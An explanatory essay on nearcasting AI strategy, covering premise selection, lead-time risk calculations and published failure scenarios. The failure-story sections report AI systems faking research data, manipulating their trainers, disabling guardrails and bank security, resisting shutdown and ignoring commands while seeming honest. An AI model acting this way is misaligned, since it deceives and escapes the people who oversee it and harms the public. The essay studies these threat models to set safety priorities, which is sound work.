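# Nearcasting the AI transition: how scenarios of institutional failure set priorities for safety work

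## What a nearcast is and why people make one

A nearcast answers a strategic question about transformative AI on the assumption that such AI arrives in a world otherwise much like today's. Transformative AI means, roughly, AI able to change the world as much as the industrial revolution did, for instance by automating most research. The strategic questions include how an AI company should test a system it does not fully trust, when it should release that system, what a government should demand first, and which safety work deserves money now.

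Holden Karnofsky named the method in *AI Strategy Nearcasting* in August 2022, when he was helping to run Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. He believed that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history, but he found it hard to say what anyone should do about it, because an action that helps under one theory of how things will go can do harm under another. For example, slowing down the leading company helps if the main danger is that developers rush, but makes matters worse if the main danger is that a reckless developer builds advanced AI first. Deciding whether to slow it down therefore requires knowing how serious each danger is, which is very hard to judge for a technology that may be decades away. Nearcasting narrows the question by assuming a specific setting in which advanced AI is developed.

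### From now-cast to nearcast

The word "nearcast" is modeled on the now-cast, a type of election map. In 2016 the polling site FiveThirtyEight published more than one kind of projection for the American presidential race. 270toWin's *FiveThirtyEight Now-Cast* reproduces one of them, defined as "who would win the election if it were held today". 270toWin's *FiveThirtyEight Polls-Only Forecast* covers "what polls alone tell us about Nov. 8", which was election day. A now-cast is easier to produce than a forecast because it doesn't have to allow for changes between the latest poll and the vote.

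Karnofsky adapted this idea. He thought imagining transformative AI today went a little too far, so he moved the date slightly into the future and kept companies, governments and training methods recognisable. The comparison with election modelling makes nearcasts seem somewhat better grounded than they are. Election modellers have polls to work from and a result on a known date, while nearcasters have neither. But both methods reason conditionally, holding most things fixed and working out the rest.

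Because of that form, a nearcast does not predict what will happen. Someone who puts the chance of early transformative AI at 5% and someone who puts it at 80% could both write one and agree on every step, but they would disagree about how much effort to commit on the basis of it. For that choice, Zach Stein-Perlman (2023), in *Framing AI strategy*, a survey of ten ways to think about the subject, recommends multiplying the probability of each possible world by how much better it would go if people worked on it, and favouring the worlds with the highest results.

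Some invented figures show how this can favour the less likely world. Say early arrival has a 20% chance, and a programme of work would cut the risk of disaster there by 5 percentage points. Late arrival has an 80% chance, but the same programme would cut the risk by only 1 point, since many other people will have had years to help. The expected reduction in risk is 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.010 from the early world and 0.80 × 0.01 = 0.008 from the late one, so the early world contributes slightly more. Stein-Perlman calls this method crude because most research is of some use in more than one future.

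In ordinary scenario planning, a planner writes several futures, often far off, each with its own assumptions, and can then look for policies that do tolerably well in all of them. In one scenario from *Advanced AI possible futures*, by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, AI capabilities hit a ceiling once models have used up the good data on the internet. Investment stalls, small local models take over, and by 2029 the story splits into a hopeful ending and a chaotic one. By contrast, a nearcaster starts with a single set of premises close to the present and goes into much more detail, down to what a company's managers know on the day they decide whether to release a system.

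### Three reasons and a reservation

Karnofsky's first reason for nearcasting is that it gives people a starting point. Once they have worked out the best actions for a world like today's, they can ask which expected differences would change the answer. *The first type of transformative AI?*, from the research group Forethought, illustrates how that second step might go by contrasting two paths. In the first, artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most mental work) arrives while the main decision-making institutions have barely changed, and preparing to automate safety research looks especially important. In the second, AI transforms the economy first, so by the time artificial general intelligence is possible, AI is a far bigger political issue and governments may be struggling to keep up. A nearcast fits the first path well, but its advice needs revising for the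 second, starting with the parts that assume governments like today's.

His second reason is that thinking ahead is worth more if transformative AI comes soon. In that case, the world is most likely to resemble today's, as a nearcast assumes, and people will have the least time to work things out as they go. Thinking ahead may also count for more because so few others will have done it. This is probably the best of the three reasons, since it holds even if early arrival is unlikely, as long as it is likely enough to be worth preparing for.

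The third reason to make a nearcast is to learn. People can make one now and another in a few years, then compare the advice. This lets them see how their conclusions changed as the world changed, but not whether the earlier conclusions were right. Karnofsky would not call this a good feedback loop, but any feedback loop is hard to find in this field.

He acknowledges that people are arguably quite bad at reasoning about hypothetical futures, and that the most impressive human knowledge has relied heavily on observation and experiment. He expects nearcasts to deserve far less trust than good natural science, and he expects any given one to look silly in places afterwards. He makes them anyway because he thinks the evidence against futurism is weaker than people tend to claim, and because earlier futurists mostly skipped practices that forecasters now recommend, such as putting numbers on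 their predictions.

He also thinks that some claims about the future are safer than others. It is reasonable to predict that average temperatures will rise over the coming decades, even though nobody can say whether it will rain on a particular day a few weeks from now. A nearcast, on this view, should place its bets on the climate-like claims and treat the rain-like ones as scenery. Telling them apart in advance is the hard part, and Karnofsky does not pretend to have a well-grounded rule for it. (Exercises and real events offer some check, discussed later.)

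### Terms that the stories depend on

The definition of transformative AI is older than nearcasting. Karnofsky's *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence* (2016) describes it as AI that brings on a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or greater. This defines the AI by its effects and leaves open how it works inside and whether it resembles a human mind. Luke Muehlhauser reported in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* that most people who came across the definition misunderstood it, and *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compares four definitions and finds all of them somewhat ambiguous. A nearcast can avoid much of this confusion by naming a capability. Karnofsky chose AI that can do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. Whether a company has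 such a system is still a matter of judgement, but a reader can at least picture the company having it.

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. Boaz Barak (2026), in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, describes two ends of a range. At the milder end, which he calls bounded misalignment, a model does a distorted version of its task, satisfying only the letter of the instruction or violating an obvious constraint in order to finish. At the other end, a model pretends to do the task while covertly working towards something unrelated. Barak, a computer scientist with posts at Harvard and OpenAI, had the impression in July 2026 that current models mostly showed the milder kind. He does not define the boundary precisely or claim that it will hold as capabilities grow. Whether it holds affects how developers can monitor AI systems.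 They can use one system to monitor another if misalignment is bounded, but adding more monitors of the same kind achieves little if the systems might share a hidden aim.

Internal deployment is a company's use of its own AI systems before or without public release, for example to write the code and run the experiments that produce the next system. Barak disagrees that this is the cautious option, and calls training a successor one of the most sensitive uses of an AI system. Failures are also more likely to go unnoticed in a closed setting, because many independent people examine a public product.

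An institutional failure is harm that comes from how one or more organisations make decisions, communicate and respond to incentives, and not from one person or machine alone. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, builds a scenario around this kind of failure in *Catastrophe through Chaos* (2025). Every actor in it behaves plausibly, given its incentives, uncertainty and time pressure, and the result is still a catastrophe. Each can say that someone else left it no choice, because the other country was racing or the military would never have allowed a stop. A misaligned system may well play a part in an institutional failure. For example, the system misbehaves and staff see the signs, but the company releases it anyway because a rival is two months behind.

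Finally, a bad outcome is survivable if people can still correct course afterwards. An existential catastrophe is not survivable in this sense. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024), following the philosopher Toby Ord, defines such a catastrophe as human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive. A survivable outcome can still do great damage, as a ruinous cyberattack would, or perhaps a war that kills millions.

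It also applies more naturally to a moment in a story than to the whole story. Hobbhahn's scenario ends in an irreversible catastrophe, which is not survivable, but for years before that the characters live with accidents and detected attempts at deception, any of which could have prompted a change of direction. At each step of such a story, a reader can ask whether people could still turn back and who would have to do it.

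### One decisive event or accumulated damage

Ord thinks of an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event", the moment at which humanity failed. Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that this picture has dominated thinking about AI and that it leaves out another route to the same end. She sets out two hypotheses:

- **Decisive:** superintelligent AI causes an abrupt, large-scale event that leads to extinction or unrecoverable decline.
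- **Accumulative:** smaller, less severe disruptions build up over time and gradually weaken society's capacity to absorb shocks, until a triggering event causes an unrecoverable collapse.

She traces how a disturbance spreads in each. The standard example of the decisive kind is an AI system told to make as many paperclips as possible, which seizes resources and removes humans who might switch it off. The disturbance starts in that one system and reaches almost everything, because almost everything is connected to the system. It also runs in one direction, since each gain in computing power makes the next gain easier and human intervention harder.

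In the accumulative case, many different AI systems cause local problems. These spread through clusters of institutions, such as financial markets or the news media, and problems in one cluster worsen those in another. Each round of damage leaves societies less able to repair the next. Kasirzadeh draws this path as a zigzag because societies recover locally even as the overall system grows more fragile.

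Her worked example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, the world economy has split into rival blocs, fabricated media have made public debate nearly impossible, and attackers use hijacked household devices to target infrastructure. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash already unstable markets. Riots follow, and years of disinformation make it harder to restore order. Governments absorbed in crises at home cannot coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. A healthier society would also suffer badly from the same attack, but it would have a much better chance of recovering.

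This argument shows that the route is coherent, but not that it is likely, and Kasirzadeh leaves the computer simulations that might test it to future work. To the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity, she replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, as the rapid spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects showed. That supports the claim that damage can spread fast and far. It gives much less support to the claim that the damage would be permanent, since the world came through the pandemic. The step from severe damage to permanent damage looks like the weakest in the argument.

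The weakness matters less to anyone interested in survivable failures. Kasirzadeh allows a milder reading in which accumulation produces a catastrophe short of an existential one, and that reading does not need the doubtful step. Vredenburgh's *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle* (2025) draws on Kasirzadeh's distinction to argue that debates about AI safety should consider a wider range of causal mechanisms.

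The two hypotheses overlap more than their definitions suggest, because the accumulative one also involves a trigger. Barak gives the First World War as an example, since it needed both structural causes and an immediate trigger, and no party intended it to become a four-year global conflict. He expects that if the AI transition goes badly, it will similarly be a "hot mess", his name for a bad outcome that many moderate harms produce together, with no single cause. He says this is only a guess, but it changes where one would look for remedies, because preventing one trigger does little if another would have the same effect.

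### Why accumulation leads to organisations

When one decisive event causes the disaster in a scenario, the most pressing questions are largely technical, such as whether the system was aligned and whether anyone could have switched it off. Organisations also matter, since they built the system and let it run, but a good enough technical fix could in principle avert the disaster. For this kind of risk, Kasirzadeh proposes centralised control, similar to the agreements that limit nuclear weapons.

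No single fix is enough to prevent accumulated damage, because each harm was small enough for somebody to tolerate. In Hobbhahn's scenario, AI companies' systems make mistakes. Guardrails catch most of them, but some of the rest cause financial losses or deaths. Each time, the developers judge that the benefits of the current system still outweigh its harms, so they carry on and build a stronger one. Hobbhahn grants that they are right about the early systems, but they never consider the whole series of decisions, including the more capable successors that each decision brings closer.

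Kasirzadeh describes a similar "risk fragmentation problem" between institutions. One set of frameworks deals with social harms such as discrimination and surveillance, another deals with catastrophic risks, and the two rarely connect, so risks can build up unnoticed between them. A regulator can do its job well in one sector and still miss the combined risk across sectors. She proposes a network of oversight bodies that each monitor one sector and share data with the others, much as financial regulators track risks to the whole banking system. She answers the possible objection that cumulative effects are too complex to track by arguing that their complexity is why someone should measure them. She admits, however, that the monitoring tools need significant development.

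Recovery also depends on organisations. After an accident, they have to decide whether to remove the cause or only treat the symptom, and whether to tell anyone outside. A society whose organisations make these decisions well can recover from a surprising number of accidents.

### The order of work

Stein-Perlman breaks a nearcast into a series of questions: what a near future with powerful AI would look like, what goals people should have in it, what the important actors could do, and which facts make those actions possible. The last two questions are how the real world will probably differ from the scenario and what those differences change.

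A writer can build a nearcast of institutional failure in much the same way, spending more time on what goes wrong. The writer first fixes the premises, such as how long the leading developer can delay. In Karnofsky's version, an invented company called Magma has some time to delay, but not much. The writer then uses those premises to write a step-by-step failure story, followed by a success story in which people avoid catastrophe. Comparing the two gives a first idea of which decisions mattered and how valuable extra effort might be.

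It makes sense to look for remedies only once the scenario is written, because anyone who starts from a favourite safety project can always write a story in which that project prevents the failure. The search begins inside the company, where there may be only months for alignment work, and then moves to dealings between companies and governments. Ranking the remedies requires several scenarios, since a measure that helps in one may backfire in another. The ranking then has to be checked against whatever evidence exercises and real incidents provide.

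## Choosing the premises

The premises of a nearcast are the answers to six questions. Who are the actors? How near is transformative AI, and how do developers train it? How far ahead is the leading developer, and how long could it hold a system back for safety? What are governments doing? A writer who leaves one open will have to answer it halfway through the story, when it is tempting to pick the answer that suits the plot.

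The time a company can safely delay can differ a lot from the size of its lead, because it also depends on how careful its rivals are. A company two months ahead of a reckless rival has about two months to spare. If the rival is just as careful, it will probably stop to run the same tests, and both companies can take longer. Karnofsky gives two possible reasons why the leader in his nearcast has time: it may have a big advantage in money, algorithms or talent, or its closest competitors may be about as cautious as it is.

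### Two sets of premises

Karnofsky took his leading company, Magma, from a scenario by Ajeya Cotra. Magma's managers have good reason to think they could build transformative AI within about a year, and have not already built it unknowingly. Their method is what Cotra calls human feedback on diverse tasks. Roughly, trainers give an AI system a thumbs up or a thumbs down for its work on a wide range of tasks, until it becomes very good at earning approval. The system might earn that approval by working well or by fooling its graders, and Magma can't see enough of the system's inner workings to tell which.

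He also limits how far AI has changed the world before the story begins. There are many new commercial products, but economic growth has not passed 30% a year (very roughly ten times the present world rate), and nobody can use AI to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. He later adds an invented agency alongside Magma, called IAIA, which tracks advanced AI projects and acts against dangerous ones. It could be anything from a private nonprofit to a body set up by treaty. Its main power is that governments respect its advice and usually follow it.

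*Catastrophe through Chaos* assumes a more crowded field, with at least three developers within six months of each other. Researchers move between them so often that one company's improvements reach its competitors within a few months. Developers train their systems on feedback from people and other AI systems, and on tasks such as maths and programming where a computer can check the result. The systems behave well enough to be worth using, but nobody knows how to control superintelligent successors, which would be far more capable than people at almost everything.

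| Premise | Karnofsky | *Catastrophe through Chaos* |
|---|---|---|
| Actors | One leader, Magma, and an agency, IAIA | At least three developers, the US and Chinese governments, the military and intelligence services |
| How near | Magma could build transformative AI within a year | AI can replace a top researcher in 2027; superintelligence comes 6 months to 3 years after transformative AI |
| Training | Human feedback on diverse tasks | Human and AI feedback, plus tasks with checkable results |
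| Leader's margin | Large, or else the closest rivals are equally careful | Less than 6 months |
| Possible delay | 6 to 24 months | A voluntary pause is extremely unlikely |
| Governments | Much as today, perhaps guided by IAIA | No major regulation; companies and the military each half in control |

Karnofsky assumes that the world goes from something like the present to something radically different in one rapid step, so Magma faces a few enormous decisions. He says reality will probably be different in this respect, but he keeps the premise because he finds it easier to think through a few high-stakes choices first and then generalise to many smaller ones, such as a company deciding for the twentieth time in a year whether to ship a system that is slightly more capable and slightly more dangerous than the last. Accumulated damage comes from those smaller decisions, so a writer who never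 generalises to them will miss it.

He also assumes that Magma and IAIA are good actors and trust each other. This is sensible for working out what well-run organisations should do, but it is a poor premise for studying institutional failure, because nobody in the story hides a bad test result or withholds information from the agency.

Hobbhahn's premises prevent his story from testing several remedies. He assumes that no country passes adequate rules and that companies almost certainly won't pause, so the story can't show whether a rule or a pause would have worked. His pessimism about coordination is partly a starting assumption. He also can't learn what a company would do with a long lead, because no company in the story has one. And because he rules out a jump from transformative AI to superintelligence within a day, the story doesn't test whether safety measures would survive such a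 jump.

Neither writer has made a mistake here, since a nearcast needs firm premises to reach any conclusions. It would be a mistake, though, to treat a premise as a finding. By the end of the story, a reader can easily confuse the assumption that there was no regulation with a conclusion that regulation failed.

### Action risk and inaction risk

Magma can cause a catastrophe by going ahead or allow one by holding back. Karnofsky calls the first danger action risk. In this scenario, Magma trains very powerful systems to make money or cure cancer and unknowingly gives them some unintended goal. Once the systems find a way to disempower humans in pursuit of that goal, they take it. He thinks free access to the internet might be enough, because a system could exploit security holes, copy itself many times and recruit people to help.

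Inaction risk is the danger that somebody else causes a catastrophe while Magma waits. Magma's managers may decide not to build anything that could cause one, but other companies could still go ahead, and they may be less careful. Karnofsky therefore gives Magma the aims of avoiding catastrophe from its own systems and making catastrophe from anyone else's less likely.

An invented example shows how the length of the lead can reverse the advice. Suppose that whoever deploys first decides the outcome for everybody. If Magma deploys now, the risk of catastrophe from its system is 30%. Six more months of safety work would halve that to 15%. A rival's system carries a risk of 50%. The total risk is then:

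(chance that Magma is first × Magma's risk) + (chance that the rival is first × the rival's risk)

Delay makes Magma's own system safer but also makes the rival more likely to get there first. How much more likely depends on the lead.

| Case | Chance that the rival is first | Calculation | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long lead, no delay | 5% | 0.95 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.50 | 31% |
| Long lead, six-month delay | 20% | 0.80 × 0.15 + 0.20 × 0.50 | 22% |
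| Short lead, no delay | 20% | 0.80 × 0.30 + 0.20 × 0.50 | 34% |
| Short lead, six-month delay | 70% | 0.30 × 0.15 + 0.70 × 0.50 | 39.5% |

Waiting six months to do safety work cuts the total risk by nine percentage points if Magma has a long lead, but raises it by five and a half if the lead is short, because the delay probably lets the more dangerous company be first. In the short-lead case, Magma should wait only if the delay gives its rival less than about a 54% chance of being first.

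The rival's carefulness matters as much as the lead. With the same short lead but a rival whose risk is 30%, the same as Magma's without a delay, total risk is 30% if Magma deploys at once and 25.5% if it waits (0.30 × 0.15 + 0.70 × 0.30). Delay therefore helps even though the rival will probably win. Anything that makes the rival safer, such as sharing safety methods, also makes it easier for Magma to slow down.

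This calculation is also easy to misuse. Suppose two companies have an equal chance of being first. Each would carry a 30% risk if it rushed and 15% if it waited, but each believes that the other's risk is 50%. Each also thinks that waiting would raise the other's chance of being first from 50% to 90%. Each therefore calculates that waiting would raise the total risk from 40% to 46.5%, so both rush, and the real risk is 30% instead of the 15% it would have been if both had waited. Karnofsky notes that a company may be biased towards thinking the world is better off if it acts first, and he wants a high bar before anyone deploys a dangerous system on the grounds that others would do worse.

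The weakest part of the example is its assumption that the first deployment settles everything. Karnofsky expects there may be several rounds, in which Magma deploys a fairly safe system and uses it to strengthen defences or speed up alignment research, gaining time to build the next one. Early deployment could then reduce inaction risk, which the formula leaves out. Nobody can measure the 15% either. The example is useful for showing which facts to look for, starting with how long a lead companies have.

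### What the leads look like

A writer starting a nearcast in December 2026 can look some of this up. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines results from more than 50 benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems) into a single index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Seventeen models have led since then, up to June 2026, typically for about seven weeks and at most for 98 days.

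Those figures are for individual models, and a company that replaces its own best model stays in front. On Epoch AI's scores, OpenAI models held the top spot from April to November 2025, although no single model held it for long. Epoch AI also counts any higher score as a change of leader, even if the difference is well within the margin of error, and says some leads would last moderately longer on a stricter test. So a developer may stay ahead for much longer than seven weeks.

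It may not be very far ahead, though. In the same data, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April 2026, scores 161.3, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June, scores 161.0. Epoch AI estimated in a separate analysis that the best score has been rising by about 15 points a year since April 2024, so the difference equals about a week of progress. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also shows the leaders close together in ratings based on people's votes between pairs of AI answers. In March 2026, Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were all within 25 points of each other. Under the usual formula for such ratings, voters would prefer the first company's model to the fourth's only about 53% of the time. These ratings are weaker evidence than the index scores, because the voters are not judging whether a model can run a research programme.

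Other developers are further back. Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. The gap is six months if an open model counts as caught up only when its estimated score beats the older closed model's, rather than when the two scores are statistically hard to tell apart. The real gap may be larger, since open models tend to do worse on private tests and companies don't always release their best systems. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

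These gaps suggest that one company acting alone could delay by perhaps two months before a rival caught up. Karnofsky's 6 to 24 months looks out of reach for a single developer unless its rivals are careful too. If all four leading companies waited together, the next systems to arrive would be open-weight and Chinese ones, some four to seven months behind. An agreement among the four might therefore allow a delay of about half a year, the bottom of his range. This estimate is rough because it relies on public test scores and doesn't account for what each company has in its laboratory.

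### How near automated research is

Public tests don't help much with the question of nearness either. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites a result from METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a task AI systems can complete. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours and that this was near the limit of what its tasks could measure, so better evidence has to come from inside the companies.

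*Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported one such figure in September 2026. The 26% is the company's own figure for the share of work Claude leads, not a measure of speed. If AI finished that 26% instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole would go 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. The true speedup could be higher, because AI also helps with work that people lead, or lower, if the remaining work holds up the rest. The Decoder reports that human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

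Anthropic and METR have also estimated speed directly. In August 2026 Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, but it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR then reviewed the company's internal data and interviewed staff. Its report of 5 November concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The two statements are compatible because Anthropic compared its speed with what it would be without AI, while METR compared it with the company's speed a year earlier.

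Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports METR's central estimate of a 1.9-times speed-up, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, based on Anthropic's own index of test results. METR attributed about 80% of the improvement to the use of AI in research, with a great deal of uncertainty, and concluded that growth in computing power did not explain the change. Staff still used the models mainly as assistants. METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real progress, and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so readers have to take METR's judgement largely on trust.

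This evidence makes it more plausible than it was in 2022 to assume that transformative AI is a year away, though it doesn't establish that it is. The Decoder describes three futures that Anthropic has sketched: progress stalls, AI makes small companies enormously productive while people still set the direction, or AI systems improve themselves without people. Anthropic places itself in the second and considers the first unlikely. A nearcaster has to assume that the second is about to lead to the third, or at least to AI that can do nearly all the research people now do.

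Faster research could also change the lead during the scenario, so a single figure for it may not hold for long. Suppose the leader is three months ahead and AI doubles its pace of research, while its rival's pace stays the same. After six months, the leader has done a year's worth of work at the old pace and the rival has done half a year's, so the rival now needs nine months to reach the leader's position. If the rival had doubled its pace too, it would need only six weeks.

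### A set for December 2026

A reasonable starting set for a nearcast of institutional failure would be:

- Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI are at the front, with Chinese and open-weight developers several months behind.
- At least one of the four has good reason to think it can automate nearly all of its research within a year.
- Developers train language models on feedback from people and AI systems and on tasks with checkable results.
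- The leader is about two months ahead, and first place changes hands often.
- One company can delay for about two months, or all four together for four to seven.
- Washington encourages companies to police themselves, as ETV Bharat describes the Trump administration's approach.

The second premise is the nearcast's central supposition, and the others describe conditions in 2026 as well as the evidence allows. Most of them are closer to *Catastrophe through Chaos* than to Karnofsky's nearcast. The main departure is that a pause remains possible. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to slow down, and companies paused some work in 2026 (a later section covers those pauses), so ruling one out by assumption would be a mistake.

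### Choosing by elimination

CFG has published a different way to choose premises, which starts with many possible worlds and removes the ones that aren't useful. Its team listed 25 factors that could affect major decisions about AI and cut them to nine that were as independent as possible. It dropped factors that matter mainly because they cause one of the nine, such as a global recession, and factors that mostly result from the nine, such as job losses.

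Two of the nine premises concern whether AI can act as an economically useful agent and whether it can speed up AI research at least threefold. Two safety premises cover whether guardrails prevent large-scale misuse and whether alignment methods still work when people can no longer judge an AI system's output. The other five concern whether one developer is at least a year ahead of all others, whether the American lead over China is under a year, whether powerful open-weight models exist, whether the American and Chinese governments are in an all-out race, and whether at least 20 countries have agreed to binding limits.

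Each factor is either true or false, which gives 2⁹, or 512, combinations. CFG then discarded pairs and triplets of values that it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. Ruling out one pair removes 128 combinations, a quarter of the total. For example, CFG excluded every world with an all-out race between the US and China but no threefold speed-up in research, because it thought governments would not treat AI as so urgent without one. That seems too strong, since governments might race because they expect a speed-up. The team grouped the remaining combinations into about ten scenarios and revised them with help from 20 outside experts. It chose not to say how likely each scenario was, so users who want to weight them have to supply their own probabilities.

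The method is most useful to nearcasters for testing an existing set of premises. They can write the set as nine answers, flip them one at a time, and see whether the advice changes. On the figures above, no developer is a year ahead, the American lead over China is usually under a year, and research at Anthropic has not sped up threefold, though METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 times just reaches that mark. The last answer is an obvious one to flip, because a threefold speed-up might give one company a long lead or move the whole field forward together.

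Yes-or-no premises can hide important differences. Leads of seven weeks and eleven months both count as "no clear front-runner", yet in the worked example such a difference decided whether Magma should wait. Fixed thresholds also go out of date. CFG counts an open-weight model as powerful if its training took more than 10²⁷ computing operations. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026, used about a hundredth of that by Epoch AI's estimate, but scored almost exactly the same as GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of August 2025. A nearcaster who relied on the threshold would assume that no powerful open-weight models existed.

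Two of the factors that CFG dropped leave a more serious gap for anyone studying institutional failure. They are whether AI companies' security can prevent theft of their models, and whether a company has passed a danger threshold in its own safety policy without the protections that the policy requires. CFG left them out because they matter mainly through their effects on the nine factors it kept, which is fair if the aim is to describe the state of the world. But these two are among the few factors on the list that depend directly on how a company is run, so a nearcaster interested in companies should put both back and decide, before writing anything else, whether the leading developer follows its own rules.

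## Writing the failure story

A failure story starts from the premises and moves forward one decision at a time. At each step, the writer asks what a company, ministry or regulator knows, what it stands to gain or lose, and what a reasonable person in charge would do next. No one should make a foolish decision just to advance the plot. If managers release a system of doubtful safety, the story has to include the competitor, deadline or reassuring test result that made the release look sensible at the time.

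The writer also marks the recovery points, the steps at which people could still reverse the outcome. Recovery requires that someone can tell something is wrong and that someone has the power to undo it. Often people lose that power while the evidence is still coming in. Suppose a company lets an AI system run its payroll. In the first month, staff could go back to the old software in an afternoon, but they have no reason to. Three years later, the system has misdirected wages twice, but everyone who understood the old software has left. The last recovery point was somewhere in between, and probably nobody noticed it at the time.

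### Drift that nobody can date

In *What failure looks like*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) presents an alternative to the usual picture of a malicious AI that takes its makers by surprise. He assumes that companies deploy AI widely before anyone works out how to make it try to do what its users want.

The story begins with the difference between goals people can measure and goals they can't. A campaign can learn by trial and error which messages persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not whether electing her would help create the society he wants, because nobody can measure that. Machine learning makes people much better at reaching goals they can measure, and institutions already tend to pursue those goals.

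| Institution | What it can measure | What it ends up doing |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Profit | Manipulating customers, capturing regulators, and eventually extortion and theft |
| Investors | Returns on their shares | Listening to advisers who persuade them, falsely, that their money is changing the world |
| Police | Complaints and people's reported sense of security | Hiding failures and suppressing complaints |
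| Legislatures | Whether laws seem to address real problems | Spreading convincing stories about where the country is heading |

For a while, people notice each problem, choose a better measure and ban the worst abuses. Then the system becomes too complex for them to correct without help, so they give that job to AI systems too, and those systems pursue measurable targets of their own. A country that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. Meanwhile, people really are getting richer, so well-informed observers disagree about whether anything is wrong. Christiano doubts there would be a single moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong.

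In the second half of the story, some systems want influence for their own ends. Training keeps whatever behaviour scores well, and a system that wants influence would score well because pleasing its trainers is a good way to gain influence. Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce such systems. Once they exist, giving more responsibility to systems that seem honest mainly rewards seeming honest. A few fail openly. An automated company disappears with the money, or an automated police system starts seizing resources when officials try to shut it down. These failures could serve as warnings, but institutions that are good at stopping small failures may never see a medium-sized one they could learn from.

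The last recovery point comes while society could still survive many of its automated systems failing together. After that, influence-seeking systems have less reason to keep behaving well, and a war or serious cyberattack could set off a cascade of failures. In a quieter version, generals give an order and find that their automated forces ignore it. Christiano described the same threshold in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021). Once people have delegated their work to something like 100 billion AI workers, they have no other way of getting it done, and the workers could stop them from going back. A writer can track this by asking, at each step of the story, how long hospitals, banks and the power grid could run without AI.

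### The argument at the company

*How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* (Karnofsky, 2023) describes a similar drift but includes people who can see the trouble. The story starts a few years before transformative AI, with customer service systems that give false information, refuse reasonable questions and sometimes insult people. Developers create test situations that provoke this behaviour and train the systems out of it. As far as anyone can tell, the training works, and some observers conclude that the market takes care of safety. Safety testing is the first institution to fail, because it can only measure the behaviour that testers see.

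Later, AI systems do much of the research at AI companies and chip makers. They are good at safety research too, but managers give it far less money and attention, so it falls behind. Companies also start giving the systems open-ended goals, such as designing a car that outsells every existing one. Some systems fake data to make their new algorithms look better. Others steal from bank accounts or manipulate the people training them. Developers respond as they did before, and the number of incidents falls. This could mean that the systems have become honest or just better at hiding their misbehavior. Karnofsky compares the second possibility to the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who seemed unusually clean because he was so good at hiding his doping.

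The turning point is a conversation between two people at a leading company, whom Karnofsky calls A and B. A has a chart on which incidents become rarer as the models become more powerful, and expects a big enough model to have essentially none. B replies that specialists spent about a week studying a system that had stolen money and still couldn't explain why it did. B wants the company to stop until it can show that the risk is low. When A refuses, B suggests asking the government to regulate every developer, then protecting the models from foreign spies, then at least spending a larger share of the budget on safety research. The requests get smaller, but A always answers that competitors would get ahead.

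Many companies have some version of this argument, and it is probably the last good recovery point, when a company can still hold back its next model. Soon afterwards, AI systems are managing corporate finances, proposing laws and commanding drone fleets. The evidence then gets much stronger. Researchers examining the systems' inner workings find hints that many of these systems would take power if they could get away with it. AI systems inside a bank switch off its security so that another system can rob it. Many people now call for a halt, but governments don't want to fall behind other countries, and events are moving too fast anyway. By the time investigators have diagnosed one incident, developers have greatly improved the system responsible. If a diagnosis takes ten weeks and the company replaces its models every six weeks, every report describes a system that is no longer in use.

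A reader of *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* on LessWrong objected that simple engineering would prevent some of these incidents. A separate program could run each new algorithm on test cases and record the real results, so the AI couldn't fake them. That seems right, and a competent company would probably do it. But it only works when a program can check the result, and much of what companies want from AI, such as business plans and military strategy, can't be checked this way. A writer who takes the objection seriously should have the AI's deception happen in that kind of work.

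Karnofsky also thinks misalignment could turn out not to be a problem, but the transition could still fail in other ways. For instance, an authoritarian government might steal a leading model and use it to stay in power indefinitely.

### Everyone sees it coming

Hobbhahn used to expect something like Christiano's story, but with AI systems deceiving people much earlier. In *Catastrophe through Chaos*, the deception is public knowledge. AI systems regularly try to switch off their guardrails and developers catch them, but everyone keeps using the systems because they are so good at coding. Better information alone would not prevent the catastrophe, because people already know that something terrible could happen at any moment.

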